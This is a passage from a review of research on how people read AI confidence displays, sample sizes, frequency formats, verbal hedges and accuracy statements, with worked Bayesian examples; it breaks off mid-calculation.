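Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (first published in 1992), proposed a more general account in which people form an impression from the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and then adjust too little for its weight, meaning how reliable it is. They are therefore overconfident when the evidence is extreme but thin, and underconfident when it is moderate but plentiful. Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, apply the same terms to samples, with the proportion as the strength and the sample size as the weight. In an AI's record, the percentage is the strength and the number of cases is the weight.

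Two samples with different percentages can support a conclusion equally well. Suppose a coin favors either heads or tails by 60 to 40, and nobody knows which. Each head multiplies the odds that it favors heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Five heads in five tosses give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Nineteen heads in 33 tosses also have a surplus of five, so they give the same probability. But the short run is 100% heads and the long one only 58%, so on Griffin and Tversky's account, people will find the short run more convincing.

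### Noticing the number and using it

In *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) tested whether practice helps. They gave a 12-question quiz to 100 people who had studied life or social sciences at university. Six questions needed only basic probability, and the other six depended on sample size. Participants averaged fewer than two correct answers on the six sample-size questions, while random guessing would average 1.5. One in five got none of these right, and only two participants got more than four.

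The participants then played 80 rounds of a game. Two groups of dots appeared on the screen, each growing from 10 dots to 320, and the player had to decide whether the groups came from populations with different averages. Players could answer at once or wait for more dots. They got better at the game, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples. But they scored no higher on a second version of the quiz, and neither did the players who had improved most. About a third of the participants had done poorly on the basic probability questions, so trained statisticians might have learned more.

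Some wrong answers came from too much caution about sample size. One question asked whether a group of animals had eaten poison. When the sample was 10, the most popular answer was to test more animals, which was correct. In another version the sample was 160, which was large enough to answer the question, but the most popular answer was the same. These participants seemed to know that more data is better but had little idea when they had enough.

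People consider sample size when they rate how far to trust a study. In a pretest for *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* (Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger, 2017), 42 people judged that a result applied more widely when the study had investigated more people. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such ratings affect a decision. Participants read fictional court cases in which the defense cited research on false memories, with a sample of either about 10 or about 1,000 people. They rated their confidence in the research and the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales.

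| Participants | Confidence, about 10 people | Confidence, about 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| With doctorates, first experiment | 43 | 70 |
| With doctorates, second experiment | 50 | 73 |
| Without doctorates, first experiment | 53 | 68 |
| Without doctorates, second experiment | 54 | 65 |

The sample size clearly affected confidence in the research in every group, but the researchers found no effect on guilt ratings. The research always favored the suspect, so participants who trusted it more should have been readier to acquit. But their average confidence in the research had almost no relation to how guilty they thought the suspects were. They may have given the research no weight in their verdicts, in which case its sample size couldn't matter either. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no cases without research for comparison.

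The conditions also made the sample size easy to notice. One sample was a hundred times the size of the other, each participant read several versions of the same case, and a glossary had explained the research terms beforehand. A reviewer who sees "18 of 20" on one claim and "180 of 200" on another an hour later has far fewer cues to compare the sample sizes.

### How many cases a reader counts in effect

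Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, measured how much weight readers give to data without asking them about sample size. In their main test, 800 people recruited online stated what they believed about a proportion, such as the share of assisted living residents who have dementia, and how sure they were. They then saw the real figure as a grid of icons and stated their beliefs again.

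The researchers fitted a beta distribution to each person's beliefs before and after. Its two parameters work like counts of successes and failures, so the difference between the two distributions gives the number of cases that would have moved an ideal Bayesian reader by the same amount:

perceived cases = (α + β after) − (α + β before)

Suppose a reviewer's initial beliefs about an AI's accuracy match a record of 7 correct claims out of 10. She then reads that it got 180 of 200 right. An ideal reader would combine the two records into 187 of 210 and expect about 89% accuracy. If the reviewer's new beliefs instead match a record of 16 of 20, or 80% accuracy, she has in effect read "180 of 200" as "9 of 10".

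Kim and colleagues used one dataset of 158 people and another of 750,000. The median reader treated the first as if it had about 41 cases and the second as if it had about 52. The averages were higher, at 212 and 360, because some readers' answers implied very large samples. The researchers then swapped the sizes between the two topics. Readers were again far too uncertain about the large dataset, so the topics were not the cause.

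Individuals varied a lot around these medians. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 22 of 50 people gave the data too much weight and 17 gave too much weight to their previous beliefs. Nine moved away from the data, and only two ended up within about one percentage point of the ideal answer.

The way people had to express their beliefs may account for part of the result. In one version, they placed 100 balls in bins, each five percentage points wide. With 750,000 cases, nearly all the balls belong in one bin, but more than half the participants spread them in a symmetric hump across more than three bins. Someone who does this out of habit will seem to think the sample is small, whatever the data. However, perceived sample sizes were similar with the three other methods, which included typing in a few likely values.

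Readers might also have had a good reason to discount the large sample. A survey can be unrepresentative however many people answer it, and extra answers then soon add little. The earlier formula for correlated cases describes this doubt. If any two answers share a correlation of 1/55, then 158 answers count as 41 independent ones and 750,000 count as 55, which is close to what Kim and colleagues found. But it is easy to find a correlation that fits two medians after the fact, and another of their experiments suggests that doubt about the survey is not the whole explanation. Some readers saw an animation of results that other samples of the same size might have produced. Their updated beliefs came closer to the ideal ones, although the animation showed only the effect of chance and gave no reason to think the survey more representative.

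### "200 residents like you"

Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, tested how showing the number of cases beside an AI's confidence affects people's acceptance of its predictions. Their 86 participants imagined a retirement village that had bought an AI to predict which residents were at risk of coronary heart disease. For each of four residents, participants read a short description, guessed the outcome, and then saw the AI's prediction with a one-sentence explanation. They rated how likely they were to accept the prediction, from 1 to 7, and rated it again after seeing how certain the AI was. The change between the two ratings shows the effect of the added figure.

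The figure came in two forms. In the confidence form, people read that the AI was, for example, 90% confident, based on its past performance. The count form included the same percentage and added that, out of 200 residents with the same age, blood pressure and triglyceride level, the AI had correctly predicted that 180 (90%) were at risk. Of the participants, 29 saw only the confidence form and 28 saw only the count form. Another 29 saw the confidence form and then the count form for each resident, and gave a rating after each form. The percentage was 65% or 90%, and the number of similar residents was 20 or 200.

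The percentage had the largest effect. In the two groups that each saw one form, acceptance rose by 0.50 points on average after a figure of 90% and fell by 0.25 after 65%. Zukerman and Maruf suggest that people may need to see high confidence before they become more willing to accept a prediction. Another possible explanation is that participants had assumed the AI was right more than 65% of the time. Participants' self-rated skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

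The number of cases had a clear effect in only one group. Among people who saw only the count form, acceptance rose by 0.43 points when the record had 200 cases and fell by 0.23 points when it had 20. Among people who had just seen the percentage by itself, acceptance rose by 0.26 points with 200 cases and by 0.05 points with 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the clear result has another possible explanation, because the researchers tested only four of the eight combinations, to avoid tiring the participants. Readers can calculate the change in acceptance for each of the four from the published averages and variance figures.

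| AI's prediction | Record shown | Saw only the count form | Saw the percentage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 180 of 200 (90%) | +0.89 | +0.52 |
| At risk | 13 of 20 (65%) | −0.71 | −0.66 |
| Not at risk | 130 of 200 (65%) | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Not at risk | 18 of 20 (90%) | +0.25 | +0.76 |

In the count-only group, the gap between 90% and 65% was 1.61 points for "at risk" predictions and 0.29 for "not at risk" ones. People may have trusted the longer records more, or they may have ignored the number of cases and reacted more to the percentage when the prediction was "at risk". Both explanations fit the group's four averages equally well, because every record of 200 cases had either 90% accuracy and an "at risk" prediction or 65% accuracy and a "not at risk" one. People who saw the percentage first became more willing to accept the prediction after 18 of 20 than after 180 of 200, but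 those two records also came with different predictions.

The group that saw only the confidence form judged the same four residents without seeing any counts, so its answers could help to separate the explanations. If they followed the same pattern, the number of cases could not be the cause. Zukerman and Maruf do not report that comparison.

Participants who saw both forms preferred the count form. When asked which would help them decide whether to accept the prediction, they chose the count form in 90 of 116 answers and the confidence form in 10. They also thought the count form was more complete and more helpful for understanding the AI. But they always saw it second, and it contained everything in the confidence form plus an extra sentence, so it was bound to look more complete. Among people who saw only one form, ratings for the two were about equal.

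The experiment can't show whether either form leads to better decisions. The researchers chose the percentages and counts to be round numbers that were easy to take in, whereas the classifier's actual accuracy was 69% on 145 test cases. Participants made their ratings without learning which predictions were right, so the study measures their willingness to accept advice, not their ability to tell good advice from bad.

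### How much the number should matter

A weak response to the number of cases is not always a mistake. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, the four records in the experiment give these chances that the next prediction is right:

| Share right | 20 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 64% | 65% |
| 90% | 86% | 90% |

Going from 65% to 90% raises the chance by about 24 points on average, while going from 20 cases to 200 raises it by about 2. An ideal reader would therefore respond about eleven times as strongly to the percentage as to the number of cases. In the group that saw only counts, the higher percentage raised acceptance by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, and the larger number of cases raised it by 0.66. If the number of cases really caused the 0.66-point difference, these participants gave it too much influence for this decision. Among those who saw the percentage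 first, the effect of the percentage was closer to five times that of the number of cases. These ratios are only a rough guide because acceptance ratings are not probabilities.

Now suppose a reader has firmer expectations. She expects the AI to be right about 70% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had seen 20 cases. If she learns that the AI was right in 18 of 20 cases (90%), she should raise her estimate to 80%, and if it was right in 180 of 200, to about 88%. But a record of 13 in 20 (65%) should lower her estimate to 67.5%, and 130 in 200 should lower it to about 65.5%. More cases are a reason to trust the AI more only if the percentage is higher than she expected. A reader who finds a large number of cases reassuring in itself will be too willing to follow an AI with a long but mediocre record.

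If a designer has already lowered the percentage from 90% to 86% to account for the small number of cases, a careful reader who sees "20 cases" beside it may lower it again. The screen would have to label the percentage as either the raw share or the adjusted estimate.

Readers neglected sample size in the study by Kim and colleagues and perhaps overreacted to it in the one by Zukerman and Maruf, but both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how sure people were of a proportion, which should depend heavily on the number of cases, while Zukerman and Maruf measured willingness to accept one prediction, which should hardly depend on it. Researchers could better test whether people understand an AI's record by asking them how far three wrong answers in a row would lower their estimate of its accuracy. The estimate should drop much more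 after a short record than after a long one.

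## Percentages, frequencies, words and graphs

The form of a confidence figure matters as well as the number of cases behind it. People react differently to the same probability when a screen shows it as "72%", "72 of 100 similar claims", "I'm fairly sure" or a bar that is 72% full.

With a bare percentage, it is unclear what the percentage is of. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day about three times in ten. New York was the only city where most people chose that meaning. In the European cities, people most often thought it would rain 30% of the time, and next most often that it would rain over 30% of the area. The reviewer who sees "not valid, 80%" could likewise think that 80% of the amount claimed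 is unjustified. A count such as "right on 40 of 50 similar water-damage claims" is harder to misread because it includes the type of case being counted.

### What natural frequencies help with

Natural frequencies are counts that follow one group of cases through each split. Suppose that 10 of every 100 claims are invalid. The AI flags 8 of those 10, and it also flags 9 of the 90 valid claims. It therefore flags 17 claims, of which 8 are invalid, so a flagged claim has a 47% chance of being invalid. The same facts in percentages are a 10% base rate, an 80% chance of flagging an invalid claim and a 10% chance of flagging a valid one. To get the answer from these, the reader needs Bayes's rule:

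(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 47%

People who neglect the base rate tend to give an answer close to 80%. The counts make that mistake harder because they already reflect how rare invalid claims are. This advantage disappears if the counts start from separate groups, as in "80 of 100 invalid claims and 10 of 100 valid ones", because the reader then has to supply the base rate. Cao and colleagues cite research in which frequency statements reduced or even reversed base-rate neglect, overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone).

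The reviewer does not need to apply Bayes's rule to a single confidence score if the AI's scores are calibrated on claims like hers. A score of 47% then already includes the base rate, so rewriting it as "47 of 100" saves her no arithmetic. She could even make an error by remembering that few claims are invalid and lowering the 47%, which would include the base rate twice. The "47 of 100" format still lets her see which class of claims the figure describes, but whether that improves her decisions is a separate question from whether natural frequencies help with Bayes's rule.

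### Four ways to show a skin cancer score

Cao and colleagues tested the question with 50 people, most of them young and none trained in diagnosing skin cancer. Participants memorized five warning signs and then judged 15 images, three of melanomas and 12 of harmless moles. For each image, they answered "cancer" or "benign" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's answer and gave a final answer and confidence rating, without learning whether they were right.

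Each participant saw one of four displays. The first showed only the AI's answer. The second added the raw confidence score, such as 82, and the third showed the score after beta calibration, such as 72. The fourth turned the calibrated score into a frequency statement: the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and "51 out of the 72 would actually be benign".

The participants were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% with advice, compared with 80% for the AI. They were cautious, saying 59% of the images showed cancer when only 20% did. They disagreed with the AI on exactly half of the 750 judgments and switched to its answer in 53% of those cases. The table shows how their switching differed between displays.

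| Display | Did people switch more when the AI was more confident? | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No clear relation | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No clear relation | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | No clear relation | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

People who saw the frequency display followed the AI more readily when it was more confident, as a designer would want, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw the other displays. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. With only about 20 cases per display, the experiment would probably have missed even a fairly large improvement.

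The images used also limited how much any display could help. In 86 cases, the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Half of these came from one melanoma that the AI called benign with a raw confidence of 94%. At first, 86% of participants called it cancer, but only 46% did after seeing the advice. People who pay attention to confidence are more likely to follow a mistake like this. Across the 15 images, the AI's raw confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.69, so it was only a moderately useful guide.

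The frequency display also affected people's confidence in their own answers. When they agreed with the AI but the final answer was wrong, their confidence rose by an average of 13 points with no figure and 10 points with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points with the frequency display. However, they didn't feel they understood the frequency display better. Self-rated understanding averaged 3.5 out of 5 for the frequency display, 3.3 for the raw percentage and 3.8 for the calibrated percentage.

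People whose first answer was "cancer" were also less willing to switch than those who had first said "benign". Their odds of switching were about 60% lower, after adjusting for other factors. This may be reasonable, because missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary visit to the doctor. A person who thinks so should require a higher confidence score to accept "benign" than to accept "cancer", however the score is displayed.

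### What "51 out of the 72" means

The frequency display is oddly worded. Its figure of 51 is the confidence score of 72% multiplied by itself (100 × 0.72 × 0.72) and rounded down. Dividing 51 by 72 gives about 71%, which differs from the original score only because of rounding.

If 100 images all get a 72% score for "benign", a classifier that picks the likelier answer would call all of them benign, and about 72 of those answers would be right if its scores are calibrated. In their derivation, Cao and colleagues instead suppose that the AI would call 72 of the images benign and the other 28 cancer. A simpler and more accurate sentence would be "Of 100 images with this score, about 72 are benign."

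A careful reader can still get the right probability by dividing the two numbers. A hasty one may notice "100" and "51" and conclude that the AI is hardly better than a coin toss. The error is larger at low scores than at high ones:

| Calibrated score | Numbers in the sentence | Reader who divides | Reader who takes the last number out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60, then 36 | 60% | 36% |
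| 72% | 72, then 51 | 71% | 51% |
| 90% | 90, then 81 | 90% | 81% |

A hasty reader sees the gap between a 60% score and a 90% score as 45 points instead of 30. This could explain why switching followed the AI's confidence only with this display, and why confidence dropped when people and the AI made the same mistake. Most of those shared mistakes probably came from one mole that 88% of participants wrongly called cancer. The AI made the same error with a raw confidence of 64%, its lowest, and a score in that range makes the last number look very poor.

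The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using counts from the effect of squaring the score. Only about 13 people saw each of the three displays with a figure, so a few unusual participants could also have affected the results. A fairer test would compare "72%" with "72 of 100".

Even the simpler sentence could mislead in another way, because "of 100 images" sounds like a record of 100 past cases, like the counts that Zukerman and Maruf showed. Here the 100 is hypothetical, and Cao and colleagues had only 50 images to check the calibration on. A screen should distinguish an estimate ("we would expect about 72 in 100") from a record ("right in 18 of 20"), or readers will think the estimate is based on more evidence than it is.

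### Confidence in words

Language models can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people recruited online. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were lightly edited responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

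One group saw the answers without hedges. The other two groups saw hedges on half of the answers. One of these groups saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw general hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
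|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer same as the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Right overall | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Right when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points, mostly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The smaller gain from general hedges could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or agreement, so these results don't show that first-person hedges work better. People were less willing to use the system after first-person hedges than after general ones.

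It may seem strange that random hedges could help. But this AI was right only half the time, and people without it did at least as well as any group that had it, so almost anything that made them rely on it less was likely to improve their answers. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge on a particular answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% if the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.9% to 89.2% if the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, random hedging would change their accuracy on the hedged answers by

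0.20 × 8.4 − 0.80 × 3.7 = −1.3 points

The same calculation gives a loss of 6.3 points for general hedges. On these rough estimates, a first-person hedge is worth adding only when the answer has at least a 31% chance of being wrong, and a general hedge only when that chance is at least 43%. So the model or its designer must already have a confidence score to add hedges where they help.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanation alone conveys that score to readers. They ran experiments with 301 people and three older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the models' confidence from token probabilities, which participants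 never saw.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did only a little better than chance at this. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the sets contained more questions that were hard for the models than an ordinary test would. On the multiple-choice sets, the models were right only about half the time.

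Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in long and short versions and a version with no reasons. People's estimates rose as the wording became more confident. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the version with no reasons).

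The researchers also reanalyzed only the judgments where the wording had matched the model's confidence, such as those where a low-confidence answer came with "I am not sure". In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a system whose words consistently matched its confidence, and people might learn to read such a system more closely or start to ignore it. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in the subset. Few of them knew the subjects, so recognizing a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

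Phrases also lose detail. If an investigation costs $150, the reviewer should check a claim that the AI rates as valid with 80% confidence and pay one that it rates as valid with 90% confidence. If the screen shows "somewhat sure" for both, she can't tell which one to check. Words are probably enough when the only choice is whether to check an answer further, but people need a number when a decision depends on a threshold.

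### One figure or many

A long answer can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) followed up the study by Kim and colleagues by testing whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions of the same kind, again with an AI that was wrong on four. One group saw no information about uncertainty, another saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the reasoning steps with a percentage on each, and the last saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red.

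More detailed displays did not make people more careful, and no display reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The single bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but both made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also searched the internet less and checked fewer of the links. They seem to have relied on the percentages on the steps instead of checking the facts.

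The displays differed in the source of their scores as well as in their level of detail. The shading came from token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used percentages that the model generated when prompted. A model can assign high probabilities to the words of a medically false sentence, so the sentence can appear with almost no red shading. The researchers deliberately kept scores that were too confident, because current methods often produce them. The findings therefore describe how people react to these displays as they exist now, and better calibrated scores might have different effects.

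### Comparing accuracy to something familiar

Another idea is to explain a percentage with an analogy. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the same figure and was told that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid or the punctuality of French trains.

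The AI was right on seven of the ten applications. People's final accuracy was 54% with advice alone, 55% with the percentage and 48% with an analogy. Neither the percentage nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the AI or how well they chose when to follow it. He and colleagues suspect that the analogies drew attention to the risk of trusting the system, while people overestimated their own skill. But the analogy group was less accurate without a clear change in reliance, so it may instead have made worse first judgments.

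Many participants disliked the analogies. Of the 57 who commented negatively, 14 said the percentage was clear enough and another 14 didn't know the thing it was compared with. Some applied their opinion of that thing to the AI. One participant, who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong, decided the AI must be too.

In a second study, 248 people saw all three analogies, each with four loan applications. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, averaging 5.1 against 1.7 on a six-point scale, but relied on the AI about equally with each analogy. This suggests that unfamiliar examples were not the main problem. The study didn't test whether analogies help at all, since every application came with one.

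The analogy could have helped little even if people had understood it perfectly, because it described the system's overall accuracy and did not show which three pieces of advice were wrong.

### Intervals, icons and dots

Graphs can show a range of possible values as well as a single figure, often with a line or error bar around a percentage. For an AI that was right in 18 of 20 cases, the bar would run from 70% to 97%. Kim and colleagues cite research in which even scientists misread error bars. A reader could easily think that the AI's confidence varies between 70% and 97% from claim to claim, so the label should explain that the bar shows the uncertainty in estimating the AI's long-run accuracy from only 20 cases.

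An icon array shows a proportion as a set of symbols with some filled in, so readers can see it without doing arithmetic. Designers often use 100 icons regardless of the number of cases, so 18 correct out of 20 and 180 correct out of 200 both appear as 90 filled icons. Using one icon per case would show the difference, but a large record would not fit on the screen.

A quantile dot plot suits a forecast of an amount, such as the cost of a repair. The designer divides the predicted distribution into, say, 20 equally likely parts and draws one dot for each along a scale of costs. If three of the 20 dots lie above $6,000, there is a 15% chance that the repair will cost more than that. The reviewer can work out the chance of exceeding any other amount by counting dots in the same way, which an interval doesn't allow. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Prabhudesai and others in which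 dot plots made people who were valuing houses slow down and think more analytically. For a yes-or-no question, a dot plot has no advantage over an icon array, because the dots can go in only two places.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

None of these displays shows why the AI is unsure. Sometimes claims with similar information in the file have different outcomes, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. At other times the model was trained on too few similar claims to estimate how they usually turn out, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More training cases would reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

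One way to separate them is to train several models on different samples of the past cases and compare their probabilities for a new one. If p is each model's probability that a claim is valid and p̄ is the average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the models' estimate of the noise, and the variance measures their disagreement, a proxy for missing knowledge. If five models all give a claim a 60% chance of being valid, the total is 0.24, and all of it is noise. If they instead give 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the average is still 60% and the total still 0.24, but 0.16 is noise and 0.08 is disagreement.

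If 60% is a calibrated figure for both claims, a reviewer who has to decide at once should treat them alike. If she can get help or more information first, it is useful to know whether the models disagree or all give 60%. A colleague who has handled many such claims may know something the models haven't learned, which could help when they disagree. If they all give 60%, a colleague reading the same file may do no better, and it makes more sense to ask for another document or phone the claimant.

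The accuracy of the split depends on the models. If they were all trained on records that miss the same kind of fraud, they can all give 60% and be wrong, and the formula will count the uncertainty caused by the missing cases as noise. The split also depends on the information available. If the insurer starts recording whether the claimant was at home when the pipe burst, a model can learn some of what looked like noise.

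## Overall accuracy and case-by-case confidence on the same screen

On one screen, the reviewer might see "not valid, 95%" and, underneath, "this system was right on 80% of test claims". She can use the 80% to judge how far to trust the system in general, and the 95% to help her decide whether to follow this piece of advice.

### How to combine the two figures

If the confidence score is calibrated for claims like hers, the overall accuracy adds nothing about this one. Suppose one AI is right on 81% of claims and another on 60%, and both have calibrated scores. A 95% from the weaker system is worth exactly as much as a 95% from the stronger one, though she will see it less often. (If she has already reached the opposite answer, the AI's record in disputes still matters.)

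The overall accuracy becomes useful when she doubts the calibration, because calibrated scores have to average out to the system's accuracy on the same cases. One of the systems in the earlier example of 100 claims gave 99% on 60 claims and 90% on 40, and was right on 80. Its average score was

0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 90% = 95.4%

so the scores were 15.4 points too high on average. A reviewer who sees only the scores follows the AI on every claim and gets 80 right. If she also knows the average score and the overall accuracy, she can take 15.4 points off each score, which leaves 83.6% and 74.6%. She is right 75% of the time on her own, so she now keeps her own answer on the 40 lower-scored claims and gets 84 right.

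This correction is crude. The true figures were 90% and 65%, and the lower score fell below her threshold by less than half a point. The overall accuracy must also be measured on the same kind of claims as the scores, and a supplier's test set may not contain such claims. But the correction takes almost no extra work, because a designer who already displays the overall accuracy could display the average score beside it.

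Sometimes the reviewer has no idea whether the scores mean anything. Say she thinks it equally likely that they are calibrated and that they are noise, and that a score of 95% would be no more surprising in one case than in the other. For a system that is right 80% of the time, she should then put the chance that this advice is right at

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

By the same calculation, a score of 60% gives an estimate of 70%. The more she doubts the scores, the closer her estimate should stay to the overall accuracy.

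### How people respond to an accuracy figure

Most people don't do this arithmetic, and some barely notice the size of the figure. The earlier remark that any accuracy figure, even 50%, makes people rely on an AI more comes from Lai and Tan (2019), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Half the reviews came from a travel site, and the other half were written by people paid to invent them. A simple classifier got 87% of the reviews right. Each version of the screen had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

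| What participants saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer, with the most important words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and its accuracy of about 87% | 74.6% |

The researchers then told other groups that the same AI was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. People followed it a little less as the claimed figure fell, but those who read "50%" still followed it more than those who saw no figure. When the researchers added that 50% "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the advice about 10% less and no longer differed from those who saw no figure.

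Participants were guessing, so following an AI that was right half the time would not have made them less accurate. The same misreading would lead a reviewer who is right on 75% of claims to make many more errors.

The large gains in the table came mostly from following the AI more often, and hardly at all from choosing better when to follow it. Someone who follows the AI on a share t of reviews, without regard to whether it is right, will be correct on

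0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

of them. People who saw the highlighted words followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews, which by this formula gives 71.2%. Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so their choice of when to follow added only about one point. Even highlighting words at random made people follow the AI more. With an AI this much better than its users, almost anything that increases reliance will improve their accuracy.

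Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how the influence of a stated accuracy changes after people have seen the system perform. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted the results of 40 speed dates. For each date, they read about one person and their date, predicted whether that person would want to meet again, saw the AI's prediction, and could then change their own. Some read nothing about the AI's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of past dates. The AI's 40 predictions were the same for everyone. After the first 20 dates, participants saw how accurate they and the AI had been so far. The AI's accuracy at that point was always 80%.

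A higher stated accuracy made people switch to the AI's answer more often and say they trusted it more. The effect shrank after the halfway screen but did not vanish. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the observed accuracy. The stated accuracy still affected people's trust after they had seen the AI get every date right, but it had at most a very small effect after they had seen it get only 55% right. In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated accuracy was.

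Twenty cases can be enough to overturn an accuracy figure from a test on hundreds if the discrepancy is large. If an AI is right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets 11 or fewer of 20 cases right is less than one in 10,000. Someone who sees that result can reasonably conclude that the new cases differ from the test cases and ignore the 90% figure. A result of 16 or fewer would occur about 13% of the time, so it is only weak evidence against the figure.

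Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals changed their minds at the halfway point. People seemed to compare the AI's accuracy with their own and trust it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of the accuracy they had read about. This is the right comparison for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad.

### Adding a confidence score

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with a confidence score on every prediction. They divided 1,224 people into eight groups, one for each combination of stated accuracy (60% or 90%), observed accuracy on the first 20 dates (55% or 95%), and confidence scores (all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%). Participants again gave their own answer first. They also estimated the chance that each prediction was right and, at the end, rated their trust in the AI.

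The table gives the effects in the second half, after people had learned how the AI did in the first. Effects are measured in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. At a d of 0.2, a random person from the higher group has a 56% chance of scoring above a random person from the lower one, and at 0.75 the chance is 70%.

| Change | Belief that the advice is right | Switching to the advice | Self-rated trust |
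|---|---|---|---|
| High scores instead of low | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10, uncertain |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The pattern was similar in the first half, when people had only the confidence scores and the AI's stated accuracy. Among those with the less accurate AI, high confidence scores raised people's estimates of the chance that a prediction was right by 7.2 points on average but had no reliable effect on switching. The higher stated accuracy raised those estimates by only 2.7 points but increased switching by 5.5 points. In the second half, a high stated accuracy increased switching only if the observed accuracy was also high.

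Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as the AI's own estimate. They also point out that the effect on belief could be simple anchoring, because participants read a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the advice was right and then had to estimate that chance on the same scale.

The design offers another explanation for the weak effect on switching. Participants' first answers were right 54% of the time in the first half. Suppose the AI's score is 65%, which is in the middle of the low range, and that the score is calibrated and the two make independent mistakes. In a disagreement, the AI is then right

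(0.65 × 0.46) / (0.65 × 0.46 + 0.35 × 0.54) = 61%

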